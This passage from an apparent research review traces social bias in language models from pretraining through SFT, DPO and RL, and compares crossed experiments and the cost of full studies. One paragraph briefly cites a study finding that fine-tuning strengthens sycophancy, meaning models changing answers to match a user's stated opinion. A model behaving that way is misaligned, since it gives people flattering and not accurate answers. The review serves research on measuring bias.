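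Another check is to repeat a test in different forms. Rennard and Xypolopoulos collected survey answers in three ways: as a distribution over 1,000 imagined people, as the choices of one simulated person at a time, and as the probabilities of the answer letters. With each method, one of two characteristics explained the models' errors better than both combined in 75% to 83% of comparisons. A finding that holds across such changes is unlikely to come from one particular prompt.

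The early rise in bias appears in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, which were trained on different texts. This makes it unlikely that one unusual corpus produced the pattern. But researchers tested both on the same sentences, so a flaw in those sentences could affect both results in the same way.

### A measurement protocol

A study that follows bias from the first checkpoint to the finished assistant could avoid most of these problems with the following steps:

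1. Use the same plain prompt at every stage, in a form that a base model can continue. Test the fine-tuned models a second time with the chat format, to see what the format adds.
2. Score sentence probabilities at every checkpoint, and add generated answers once nearly all of them are valid. Report both from then on, because the overlap shows whether the two measures move together. Publish the share of valid answers, and leave a gap in the graph where a measure fails.
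3. Present multiple-choice options in every possible order. A model that always picks "A" will then choose each option equally often, which makes the habit easy to detect.
4. Track the ability that each test requires. For StereoSet, this is the preference for sensible words over unrelated ones. For WinoBias, it is the ability to work out whom a pronoun refers to. At step 3,000, OLMo 2 1B scored 51% on WinoGrande, a general test of this ability on which guessing gives 50%, so a small WinoBias gap at that point would not be evidence of fairness.
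5. Keep the version of the benchmark and the scoring rule fixed, and publish the answers to individual items so that other researchers can apply a different rule.
6. Report each type of bias separately as well as the overall score, with the number of items and the untrained model's score for comparison.

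## What do the fine-tuning stages change?

Fine-tuning has barely changed overall stereotype scores in the open models that researchers have tracked, but it can noticeably change what a model writes. In Olmo 3 7B, the odds that an invented worker in a story is a woman roughly tripled between the base model and the finished assistant, though carpenters and mechanics remained the workers least likely to be women. A researcher has to know which model the developers started from before attributing a change like this to fine-tuning.

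### Finding the true starting point

Yahia and colleagues checked this for OLMo 2 1B by comparing the weights of its versions. They used cosine similarity, which treats two sets of weights as long lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching weights, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of the list as a vector. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For (3, −1) and (3.1, −0.9) it is 0.999, and for (3, −1) and (1, 3) it is 0.

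Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays very similar to its starting model. The median similarity between the base and fine-tuned versions was 0.9999 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.987 for Llama 3.2 1B. For OLMo 2 1B, similarity to the finished assistant was 0.973 at step 1,000 of mid-training, 0.990 at step 11,000 and 0.995 at the last step, but −0.00003 for the released base model.

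The assistant's starting point was therefore the last mid-training checkpoint. We would expect a similarity near zero between two models with different random starting weights, so the released base model probably comes from a separate run. Comparing it with the assistant would mix the effect of fine-tuning with chance differences between the two runs.

The CrowS-Pairs scores that Yahia and colleagues published for both models show how misleading the wrong comparison would be. The table gives the change in the stereotype score, in percentage points, up to the finished assistant:

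| CrowS-Pairs items | Pairs | Measured from the released base model | Measured from the true starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,677 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Physical appearance | 72 | +9.7 | +2.8 |
| Disability | 65 | −7.7 | −1.5 |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | −2.2 | −7.5 |
| Religion | 111 | −2.7 | +0.9 |

Comparing the wrong pair of models makes fine-tuning appear to greatly increase bias about physical appearance and greatly reduce bias about disability. Most of each apparent change comes from the difference between the two runs. The wrong pair also hides most of the fall in bias about sexual orientation and reverses the direction of the change for religion. Activation patching would have been invalid too, because it works only between related models. A researcher might have concluded that fine-tuning had replaced the process behind the bias.

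With the right starting point, the scores can be followed from stage to stage. These are the four types of bias that changed most:

| CrowS-Pairs items | Last mid-training checkpoint | SFT | DPO | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.7% | 59.1% | 59.9% | 59.7% |
| Race | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 62.2% | 64.7% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Nationality | 53.2% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
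| Sexual orientation | 48.4% | 40.9% | 41.9% | 40.9% |

In all four, most of the change happened during SFT. The rises and falls nearly cancel in the overall score, which is why it looks stable. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the fall for sexual orientation amounts to only seven sentence pairs and all the scores come from one series of fine-tuning runs.

### Stories about workers in Olmo 3

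Gadhia and colleagues collected 19,200 stories about workers in 15 occupations from four versions of Olmo 3 7B: the base model and the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints. The prompt stated the worker's gender for half the stories and left it to the model for the other half.

For the second half, they estimated how each stage changed the odds that the worker was a woman. The odds are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man, so a share of 80% gives odds of 4. Gadhia and colleagues used a logistic regression, which separates the effect of the stage from the effects of occupation, education and the randomness setting:

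| Stage | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

The same change in the odds has different effects on the share of women, depending on where an occupation starts. Here are three invented starting points:

| Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
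| 5% women | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 50% women | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 90% women | 95% | 96% | 97% |

Women became more common in every occupation during fine-tuning, but the occupations' ranking by share of women stayed the same. The differences between occupations were far larger than those between stages. The odds that a secretary was a woman were more than 1,000 times the odds that a carpenter was.

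The regression assumes part of this persistence, because it applies the same multiplier to every occupation at a given stage. It could not detect a stage that changed the stories about carpenters but not those about nurses. The rates for individual occupations are better evidence. Stories about male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have a woman as the main character. Thaler and colleagues had reported something similar for the first OLMo model, in which fine-tuning partly reduced the imbalance between men and women but preserved the occupational stereotypes.

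Whether fine-tuning made Olmo 3 more biased depends on the standard used to judge bias. For nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues first considered, the base model's stories already made the worker a woman more often than United States labour statistics would suggest. Fine-tuning widened this gap in most of the 15 occupations they chose. Judged against an even split between women and men, fine-tuning made stories about carpenters less lopsided and stories about nurses more lopsided. Gadhia and colleagues use the labour statistics as a reference point and do not suggest that models should match them.

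### How much of the shift is due to fine-tuning?

The base model continued the opening of a story, while the fine-tuned models were instructed to write one, so the jump from the base model to SFT could come partly from the prompt. Also giving the fine-tuned models the base model's prompt, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos did in their survey experiment, would separate the effect of the prompt from that of fine-tuning.

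The large change is statistically clear but has several possible causes. The SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints all received the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain the differences between them, but those differences are small and the intervals overlap widely. If we treat the SFT and RLVR estimates as independent, they are about 1.2 standard errors apart. A direct test might be more sensitive, because the checkpoints share the same base model and worker profiles. The intervals alone do not establish that the share of women rose at every stage.

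The figure of 2.31 may cover two rounds of SFT. Ettinger and colleagues first trained Olmo 3 Instruct on long chains of reasoning because this raised its average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8. They also started reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates and chose the final model afterwards, so the released RLVR model may not have come from the released DPO model. Comparing the weights, as in OLMo 2, would show whether it did.

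The regression also leaves out stories in which the second model found no gender. If the base model wrote more of these than the others, its remaining stories may not be typical of what it writes.

The change of prompt is less of a problem for the stories with a stated gender. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the content of stories about the same kind of worker varied. In the base model, stories about women varied more than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. With SFT, variety rose by 0.99 standard deviations in stories about men but by only 0.27 in stories about women, which left the stories about women about 0.50 standard deviations less varied. The gap was similar after DPO and RLVR. The new prompt was the same for both genders, so it could explain this reversal only if it affected stories about men and women differently. Fine-tuning may thus have made women more common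 in Olmo 3's stories while leaving the stories about them less varied than those about men.

### Why word counts do not explain the shift

Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the data for the Instruct SFT stage. It contained 7.7% more female words (such as "she" and "aunt") than male ones, 2.41 million compared with 2.24 million. That difference seems far too small to more than double the odds. In the texts that mentioned one of the 15 occupations, most of the workers were men, so copying those proportions would have moved the stories in the opposite direction.

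This rules out a simple explanation based on overall counts, but the data could still be responsible. For the occupations, Gadhia and colleagues labelled the gender in the users' messages, but SFT trains a model to reproduce the answers. If users mentioned male engineers and the answers told stories about female ones, their count would miss the relevant text. They also did not examine the data from the earlier round of SFT on reasoning.

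A small group of examples could also have a large effect on one kind of request. Suppose 10,000 of the roughly two million SFT examples ask for a story about an invented worker, and 8,000 of the answers are about women. If each story contains ten gendered words that match its main character, these examples add 80,000 female words and 20,000 male ones. The difference of 60,000 is about a third of the surplus that Gadhia and colleagues found, yet training on these answers would still push a model toward making most invented workers women. A more informative audit would select requests that resemble the test prompts and count the male and female main characters in the answers.

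### Why sentence-pair scores can stay stable

Yahia and colleagues measured the strength of bias before and after fine-tuning with the mean log-probability difference between stereotyped and other sentences in StereoSet. The table gives the percentage change, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% (1.3 to 15.6) | −2.6% (−14.0 to 7.4) | +14.1% (3.1 to 26.8) |
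| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% (−0.6 to 5.0) | −4.0% (−9.1 to 0.4) | +9.7% (5.6 to 14.4) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% (−7.9 to 7.1) | −1.8% (−13.6 to 11.3) | −8.9% (−19.6 to 2.1) |

Only three of the nine changes are distinguishable from zero, and all three are increases. These results don't support the common assumption that fine-tuning reduces bias. The largest change, for professions in OLMo 2, is modest. The mean difference rose from 0.198 to 0.226, so the stereotyped sentence went from about 22% to about 25% more probable per token.

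These small changes are compatible with the large shift in Olmo 3's stories. The models differ, and so do the tests. The profession items in StereoSet are about the traits people associate with a job, such as whether a scientist is clever, and need not involve gender at all. Even a test of gender and occupation could miss the shift, as an invented example shows. Suppose fine-tuning triples the odds of a woman for both nurses and carpenters, which adds about 1.1 to the logarithm of the odds:

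| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about nurses in which the nurse is a woman | 88% | 96% |
| Stories about carpenters in which the carpenter is a woman | 5% | 13% |
| Log-odds in favour of the stereotyped gender, nurse | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Log-odds in favour of the stereotyped gender, carpenter | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Average of the two | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Fine-tuning increases the preference for female nurses by as much as it reduces the preference for male carpenters. Women therefore appear much more often, but the average strength of the stereotype, meaning how strongly gender depends on occupation, does not change. Someone who wants to know whether a model's stories represent women fairly needs to measure both.

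### Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models themselves to compare the effects of the stages. They measured the models' positions on topics such as immigration and abortion, not social bias. They started from four base models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and asked 550 questions at regular points in training. They used another model, GPT-4o, to classify each answer as supporting a position, opposing it or neutral.

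SFT changed the answers quickly, and how they changed depended on the training data. Bhatia and colleagues trained the 3-billion-weight Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and separately on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. With WildChat, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. The probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 with Alpaca, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

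In this case, the data's content matched the outcome. Bhatia and colleagues selected the training examples that resembled their test questions and judged their positions in the same way as the models' answers. About 72% of the WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Both runs began with the same base model, so the difference between their results comes from the choice of dataset, though the two datasets differ in many ways besides their positions. A similar audit could test whether the SFT data caused the shift in Olmo 3's stories.

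The next stage, preference optimization, usually changed the answers less. When Bhatia and colleagues applied three methods with standard datasets, the models mostly kept the positions they had acquired during SFT. The researchers call the changes minimal, but this understates some of them. For example, SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised the probability of a supportive answer about climate change by 0.27.

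The likely reason for the usually small effect lies in the data. DPO makes the following quantity smaller for each pair of answers:

−log σ(β × [log(π(*better*)/π₀(*better*)) − log(π(*worse*)/π₀(*worse*))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before this stage, β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If both answers take the same position and differ only in length or tone, training the model to favour one hardly changes its position. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in the standard datasets are like this.

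They then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, DPO raised the 3-billion-weight Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53, and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO, an older method that penalizes a model for moving away from its SFT version, left it unchanged. Preference optimization can therefore change a model's positions considerably when the two answers in each pair take different positions, but the size of the change depends on the method.

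The same reasoning can be tested on Olmo 3. A large Qwen 3 model wrote many of the better answers in its DPO pairs, and a small one wrote the worse answers. If the large model writes about women more often than the small one, DPO will make women more common in the stories. Counting the male and female characters in both sets of answers would show whether that difference exists.

Bhatia and colleagues' results fit the pattern in both OLMo families, where the largest changes came with SFT. In Olmo 3, about 73% of the total change in the log-odds had occurred by the SFT checkpoint, though the change of prompt may account for part of that.

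### Prejudice that depends on dialect

Fine-tuning can also have different effects on what a model says about a group and how it treats the group's members. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined prejudice against speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. Overt prejudice appears when a prompt names a group, and covert prejudice appears when only a person's dialect hints at the group. Models trained on human preferences sometimes showed covert prejudice against AAVE speakers without showing overt prejudice. A test that only uses prompts naming Black people could therefore miss the covert prejudice.

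Those models are now several generations old. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) looked for dialect gaps in newer ones, using texts with the same meaning in AAVE and Standard American English. It mainly studied how well models handle the two dialects rather than prejudice against their speakers.

| Part of the process | Measure | Result for AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting text into tokens | Tokens per word | 0.07 more |
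| Nine base models | Prediction error per token (natural logarithm) | About 0.56 higher |
| Ten reward models | Score for the same correct answer | Higher or lower, depending on the task |
| Nine fine-tuned models | Accuracy on reasoning questions | About 3 points lower |

An error 0.56 higher means the base models gave the average AAVE token about 57% of the probability they gave the average token in the standard version. The way the text is split into tokens does not explain the gap in accuracy. When Yang fed the questions to nine fine-tuned models one character at a time, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four.

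Yang also compared the gradients that the two versions of a question produced in the base models. Their average cosine similarity was 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for two unrelated questions in Standard American English. Yang interprets this as a sign that dialect is harder for models to learn from. However, the unrelated questions came from the same benchmark and probably shared much of their style, which would raise their similarity. The gradients also came from finished base models, so they show how further training would change those models and may differ from the gradients when the models first learned the dialect.

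Reward models score answers, and developers use them to decide which answers to reinforce during fine-tuning. Yang gave each reward model the same question in Standard American English and in AAVE, followed by the same correct answer. Eight of the ten models preferred one dialect on average. Together, the models favoured Standard American English on algorithm problems and AAVE on logic and planning problems, with no clear preference in mathematics. All these effects were small. When Yang scored single words out of context, words found only in the AAVE texts scored higher than those found only in the standard ones. Yang relates this to the earlier finding about overt and covert prejudice, because in both cases a model's response to an isolated cue does not reliably predict how it treats a whole text.

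Yang concludes that the disadvantage accumulates at every step, but the experiments support only the weaker claim that dialect differences are present at every step. Tokens per word, gradients, reward scores and accuracy are different quantities, so they cannot be added up. The reward models came from organizations other than the developers of the nine language models whose accuracy Yang measured, so there is no reason to think they shaped those models. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments cannot identify when the disparities arise. To find out whether fine-tuning adds to the gap, a researcher could ask one model the same questions in both dialects before and after each fine-tuning stage, with the same prompt throughout and a verified starting point.

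## How can the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning be separated?

Researchers can separate the two effects with a crossed design, in which they fine-tune every base model on every dataset. In the most detailed experiment of this kind, the base model affected bias more than the fine-tuning dataset did, but few of the biases tested were social. For social bias, which effect is larger depends on the test, and nobody has yet shown that debiasing has to happen in pretraining.

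### A crossed design

A crossed design lets a researcher change the base model or the dataset while holding the other fixed. The stereotype scores below are invented, and each is the average of three fine-tuning runs with different seeds:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 62% | 58% | 60% |
| Base model B | 56% | 54% | 55% |
| Average | 59% | 56% | |

The main effect of the base model is the difference between the row averages, which is 5 points. The main effect of the dataset is the difference between the column averages, which is 3 points. Dataset 1 gives a score 4 points higher than Dataset 2 does in model A but only 2 points higher in model B, so the interaction is 2 points.

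Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 1.2 points. Each main effect compares two averages of six runs, so its standard error is 1.2 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 0.7 points. The interaction combines four averages of three runs, so its standard error is 1.2 × √(4/3), or about 1.4 points. Both main effects are clear, but the interaction could easily be due to chance.

The size of each effect in this table depends on how different the chosen base models and datasets are, so the table doesn't show that pretraining generally matters more than fine-tuning. If the two datasets were random halves of one collection, the dataset effect would be close to zero, even if fine-tuning had changed the models a lot. The dataset effect would also be close to zero if the datasets were very different but both lowered bias by 10 points. To detect a change that both datasets produce, the researcher also has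 to test the base models before fine-tuning.

If model A is fine-tuned three times, all three versions still come from one base model with one pretraining seed. The statistical method of Sellam and colleagues therefore treats pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds as separate sources of random variation.

### Two base models, two datasets and 32 biases

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) named this design cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They used the first OLMo model with 7 billion weights and T5, an older Google model with 11 billion. They fine-tuned each separately on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations used for OLMo's own assistant, and on Flan, the instruction data used for T5's. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 12 models.

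They tested 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. To test anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of its testing equipment a company should give to a new procedure. They then repeated the question, but first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model was swayed in the way people usually are.

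Each model's 32 scores can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so that models with similar biases lie close together. Itzhak and colleagues then grouped the models by base model, and separately by fine-tuning data, and measured how well each grouping fitted. For one model, let *a* be its average distance to the other models in its group and *b* its average distance to the models in the other group. Its silhouette is

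(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

With *a* = 9 and *b* = 10, the silhouette is 0.1. A value near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a value near 0 means they overlap. The table gives the average over all models. The "by scenario" columns use a separate score for each of 200 test situations per bias instead of one average per bias.

| Grouping | OLMo and T5, by bias | OLMo and T5, by scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, by scenario |
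|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by base model fitted better than grouping by fine-tuning data every time, but all the silhouette scores are low. In the first column, models with the same base were on average only 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. For models with the same fine-tuning data, the figure was 4%. When the results were analysed by scenario, the fine-tuning data also had a statistically significant effect, about half the size of the base model's.

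The last column comes from six models that other groups fine-tuned, three based on Llama 2 and three on Mistral. These models show the same pattern, but six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random division would match the true one a tenth of the time. This result therefore could not have passed the 5% significance test that Itzhak and colleagues used.

### Does pretraining dominate?

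Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The scores for individual biases are less uniform than that suggests. These are averages over three seeds:

| Base model | Fine-tuning data | Belief bias (valid arguments) | In-group bias | Stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| OLMo | Flan | −0.23 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.08 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
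| T5 | Flan | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.06 |

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The base model affects this bias more than the fine-tuning dataset does. Swapping the base models changes the score by about 0.3, while swapping the datasets changes it by at most 0.03. But before fine-tuning, neither base model had a significant belief bias on these arguments (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). Their scores diverged only during fine-tuning, in directions that depended on the base model, so both stages were needed to produce the difference.

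Itzhak and colleagues explain such cases with a "latent bias" that a model acquires in pretraining and that fine-tuning brings out. This is plausible, but their causal model assumes that pretraining mainly shapes the latent bias, so the experiment does not test whether it does.

The experiment is inconclusive on the two biases closest to social bias, which are in-group bias (favouring members of one's own group) and stereotyping. For in-group bias, the pattern is different. Tulu-2 led to a higher score than Flan in T5 and a lower one in OLMo. The interaction between base model and data is 0.47, compared with main effects of about 0.11 for the base model and 0.07 for the data. But the three T5 models trained on Flan scored −0.08, −0.04 and 0.67, and with so much variation between seeds, none of these effects is distinguishable from zero. The stereotyping averages all fall within the range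 that Itzhak and colleagues treat as neutral, so there was hardly any stereotyping to trace.

The base models also differ in much more than their training text. T5 learned by filling in gaps, while OLMo learned by predicting the next token, and the two differ in architecture and size. The grouping by base model reflects all of these differences. Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike in design, which makes it less likely that architecture explains the whole result.

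Another reason for caution is that the fine-tuning was lighter than usual, which would make the base model look more important. To save compute, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models made at least 85% of the original assistants' gains on MMLU, but reproduced the original biases less closely, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The original Flan-tuned T5, for example, scored 0.50 on belief bias, five times the average of its three replicas. The results for Llama 2 and Mistral partly address this concern, since the developers of those models fine-tuned all the weights.

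Other studies compare base models with their own fine-tuned versions, without crossing them. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) measured how much more often a model picked an occupation in WinoBias sentences with a male pronoun than with a female one. Across 40 occupations, this difference correlated at 0.99 between the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and at 0.98 for Falcon 40B, so fine-tuning kept the pattern across occupations almost intact. The correlation does not measure the strength of the bias, since it would still be 1 if fine-tuning had halved the bias for every occupation. The average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon.

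Not all biases come from pretraining, since some non-social ones barely exist before fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined whether models change an answer because of a hint in the prompt, such as the user's own opinion. Four of five base models did so 0.2% to 4% as often as their fine-tuned counterparts. Fine-tuning strengthened the internal signal behind the behaviour three- to fivefold.

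### Three base models and eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues reported a larger crossed experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026). They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers. They used eleven versions of the data, in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points.

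They also varied the training method, using five paths. Every model began with SFT. Some had no further training, and the others then received DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers), or both, in either order.

The models usually exaggerated the majority in their data. When 70% of the training answers were Democratic, for instance, an exaggerating model would match Democrats on more than 70% of the questions where its answer matched one of the two groups. How much the models exaggerated depended more on the training path than on the base model. Itzhak and colleagues found the reverse, but the two results do not contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues trained directly on the opinions they later tested, which naturally makes the effect of fine-tuning large. Liu and colleagues also found stronger exaggeration, on average, when they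 trained all the weights of a smaller Qwen model instead of using LoRA, which adds to the doubts about light fine-tuning.

They then gave the same models three tests of social bias. DiscrimEval, the only one not yet described here, measures how much a person's age, gender and race affect a model's yes-or-no decisions about that person. The scores after training are averages over all paths and mixtures, with the models answering directly:

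| Base model | CrowS-Pairs, before | CrowS-Pairs, after | BBQ, before | BBQ, after | DiscrimEval, before | DiscrimEval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 63.5% | 0.109 | 0.153 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% | 50.8% | 0.246 | 0.181 | 0.071 | 0.052 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 68.6% | 65.9% | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.033 | 0.037 |

The BBQ scores are for questions without enough information, and the DiscrimEval scores are for prompts that state the person's characteristics.

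On CrowS-Pairs, the base models differed by up to 15.9 points before training and 15.1 afterwards, so the choice of base model mattered far more than Liu and colleagues' training. On BBQ, the largest difference shrank from 0.137 to 0.028, so training removed most of the difference between the base models. Part of this convergence may come from how the models tend to answer multiple-choice questions, but the two tests still support different conclusions about which stage matters more.

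The mixture of opinions hardly affected CrowS-Pairs or BBQ scores. DiscrimEval scores varied with it, most when nearly all the answers came from one political party, but in no consistent direction. Fine-tuning data could still change stereotypes, because the examples here were answers to opinion surveys, and Liu and colleagues did not design them to strengthen or weaken any stereotype.

### An earlier dispute about classifiers

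In 2022, the best-known evidence favoured intervening during fine-tuning. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether stereotypes from pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning, an idea they called the bias transfer hypothesis. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks, predicting people's occupations from online biographies and flagging toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

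The researchers reduced the pretrained model's gender bias with a debiasing algorithm before fine-tuning it, but this hardly changed the finished classifier. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she", even though the researchers had removed the pronouns. They also fine-tuned a model that had random weights instead of pretrained ones, and its biases across occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary classifier.

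Pretraining may still matter despite this result, because changing the fine-tuning data did not reduce the bias much either. Balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation left the pattern of bias almost the same. For the toxicity classifier, Steed and colleagues removed from the fine-tuning data every comment that mentioned identity terms such as "gay". The pretrained model kept its pattern of bias against those terms, with a correlation of 0.93, while the model without pretraining lost it (0.09).

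The toxicity results suggest that either stage can be enough to produce the same bias. Suppose a classifier's bias score is 60% if the pretraining text, the fine-tuning data or both contain a stereotype, and 50% if neither does. When both contain it, removing it from only one leaves the score at 60%, and a researcher who tests only that change will wrongly conclude that the stage doesn't contribute to the bias. A crossed design avoids this mistake because it includes a model trained with the stereotype removed from both stages.

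These findings do not apply directly to chat assistants, since a classifier learns one narrow task from labelled examples that may be biased. Sivakumar and colleagues add that earlier studies often measured bias differently before and after fine-tuning, which could hide a real connection between the two.

### Where should developers intervene?

Yahia and colleagues, Itzhak and colleagues, and Sivakumar and colleagues all recommend paying more attention to bias in pretraining. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) makes a similar case with a different kind of experiment. It describes adjusting the weights of base models to reduce their bias, then applying the same adjustments to fine-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral. Bias also fell strongly in the fine-tuned models, with only a small loss in language ability. The paper suggests that the biases had become fixed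 during pretraining, and predicts that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base would be essentially unbiased.

The first inference is reasonable, but the experiment also counts against the view that developers have to change pretraining, because the adjustments worked on models that had already been pretrained. Another reason to doubt the prediction is that fine-tuning data can introduce a bias that the base model lacks.

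*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) comes closest to a fair comparison of the two stages. The researchers trained a model to rewrite text so that a person's gender, race or age changed. They pretrained RoBERTa-type models on original or rewritten text, then fine-tuned each on original or rewritten examples. The table shows how often the final classifiers changed their answer when the researchers rewrote the test input in the same way, averaged over five tasks (lower is better).

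| Pretraining text | Fine-tuning examples | 16 GB of pretraining text | 160 GB of pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4.75% | 4.66% |
| Rewritten | Original | 4.25% | 3.57% |
| Original | Rewritten | 4.08% | 3.23% |
| Rewritten | Rewritten | 3.39% | 3.19% |

At both corpus sizes, rewriting only the fine-tuning examples helped more than rewriting only the pretraining text, although it involved far less text. The paper describes the two effects as additive, which fits the results for the smaller corpus but not the larger one. With the smaller corpus, the separate reductions add up to 1.17 points, and rewriting both gave a reduction of 1.36. With the larger corpus, the separate reductions add up to 2.52 points, but rewriting both gave a reduction of only 1.47. In that case, rewriting the pretraining text made almost no difference once the fine-tuning examples had been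 rewritten, as one would expect if the stages were redundant.

The differences are small, and each model was pretrained only once. The model pretrained on 160 GB of original text is the released RoBERTa, which another team trained. The same rewriting model produced both the training text and the test, so the classifiers may partly have learned to ignore that model's particular edits.

To show that pretraining is the better place to intervene, a researcher would have to give each stage the same total budget, counting computing, human work and any loss of ability. The researcher would also have to follow the models through to the finished assistant. One group of models would receive no intervention, one would receive it in pretraining, one in fine-tuning, and one in both stages, with the same budget split between them. If the pretraining group ended up clearly less biased across several seeds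 and kinds of test, developers would have good reason to start there. To show that debiasing *must* happen in pretraining, a researcher would also need evidence that fine-tuning fails even with a generous budget.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison for social bias, but safety research has made a partial one. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models whose safety training began at different points in pretraining, and tests them again after ordinary fine-tuning. With standard sampling, the models whose safety training began after about 20% of pretraining were the safest after fine-tuning. The same design would work for stereotypes, with an extra group of models that receives the same effort to reduce stereotypes only during fine-tuning.

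## What would a full experiment cost, and what can cheaper ones show?

A full experiment on how one change to the pretraining data affects social bias would cost roughly $4 million to $7 million in rented computing. That price covers twelve training runs of a model with 7 billion weights, six with the change and six without. Narrower experiments can cost less than 1% as much.

### The price of twelve training runs

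A common rule puts the number of arithmetic operations in a training run at

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. For each token, the model multiplies every weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Calculating the corrections takes about four more, because the training program has to work out how the error depends on each weight and also on the inputs to each layer.

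A model with 7 billion weights that trains on 4 trillion tokens, as OLMo 2 7B did, needs about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. The H100, a widely used graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second. If training reaches 40% of that speed, one run takes 118,000 GPU-hours. An experiment with two arms of six runs each takes 1.4 million GPU-hours. Six runs per arm is roughly enough to detect a 2-point difference in CrowS-Pairs scores, if scores vary between seeds as much as they do in Pythia 410M.

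In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The twelve runs would cost $3.9 million at the first price and $5.0 million at the second. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

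Published figures suggest that the rule estimates operations well but that 118,000 hours is too low. For a Swiss model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and *Apertus* (2025) gives a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B at 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU, a speed at which 4 trillion tokens take 144,000 hours. They put this at 43% of the H100's peak, so they probably counted work that the rule leaves out, such as comparing each token with earlier ones.

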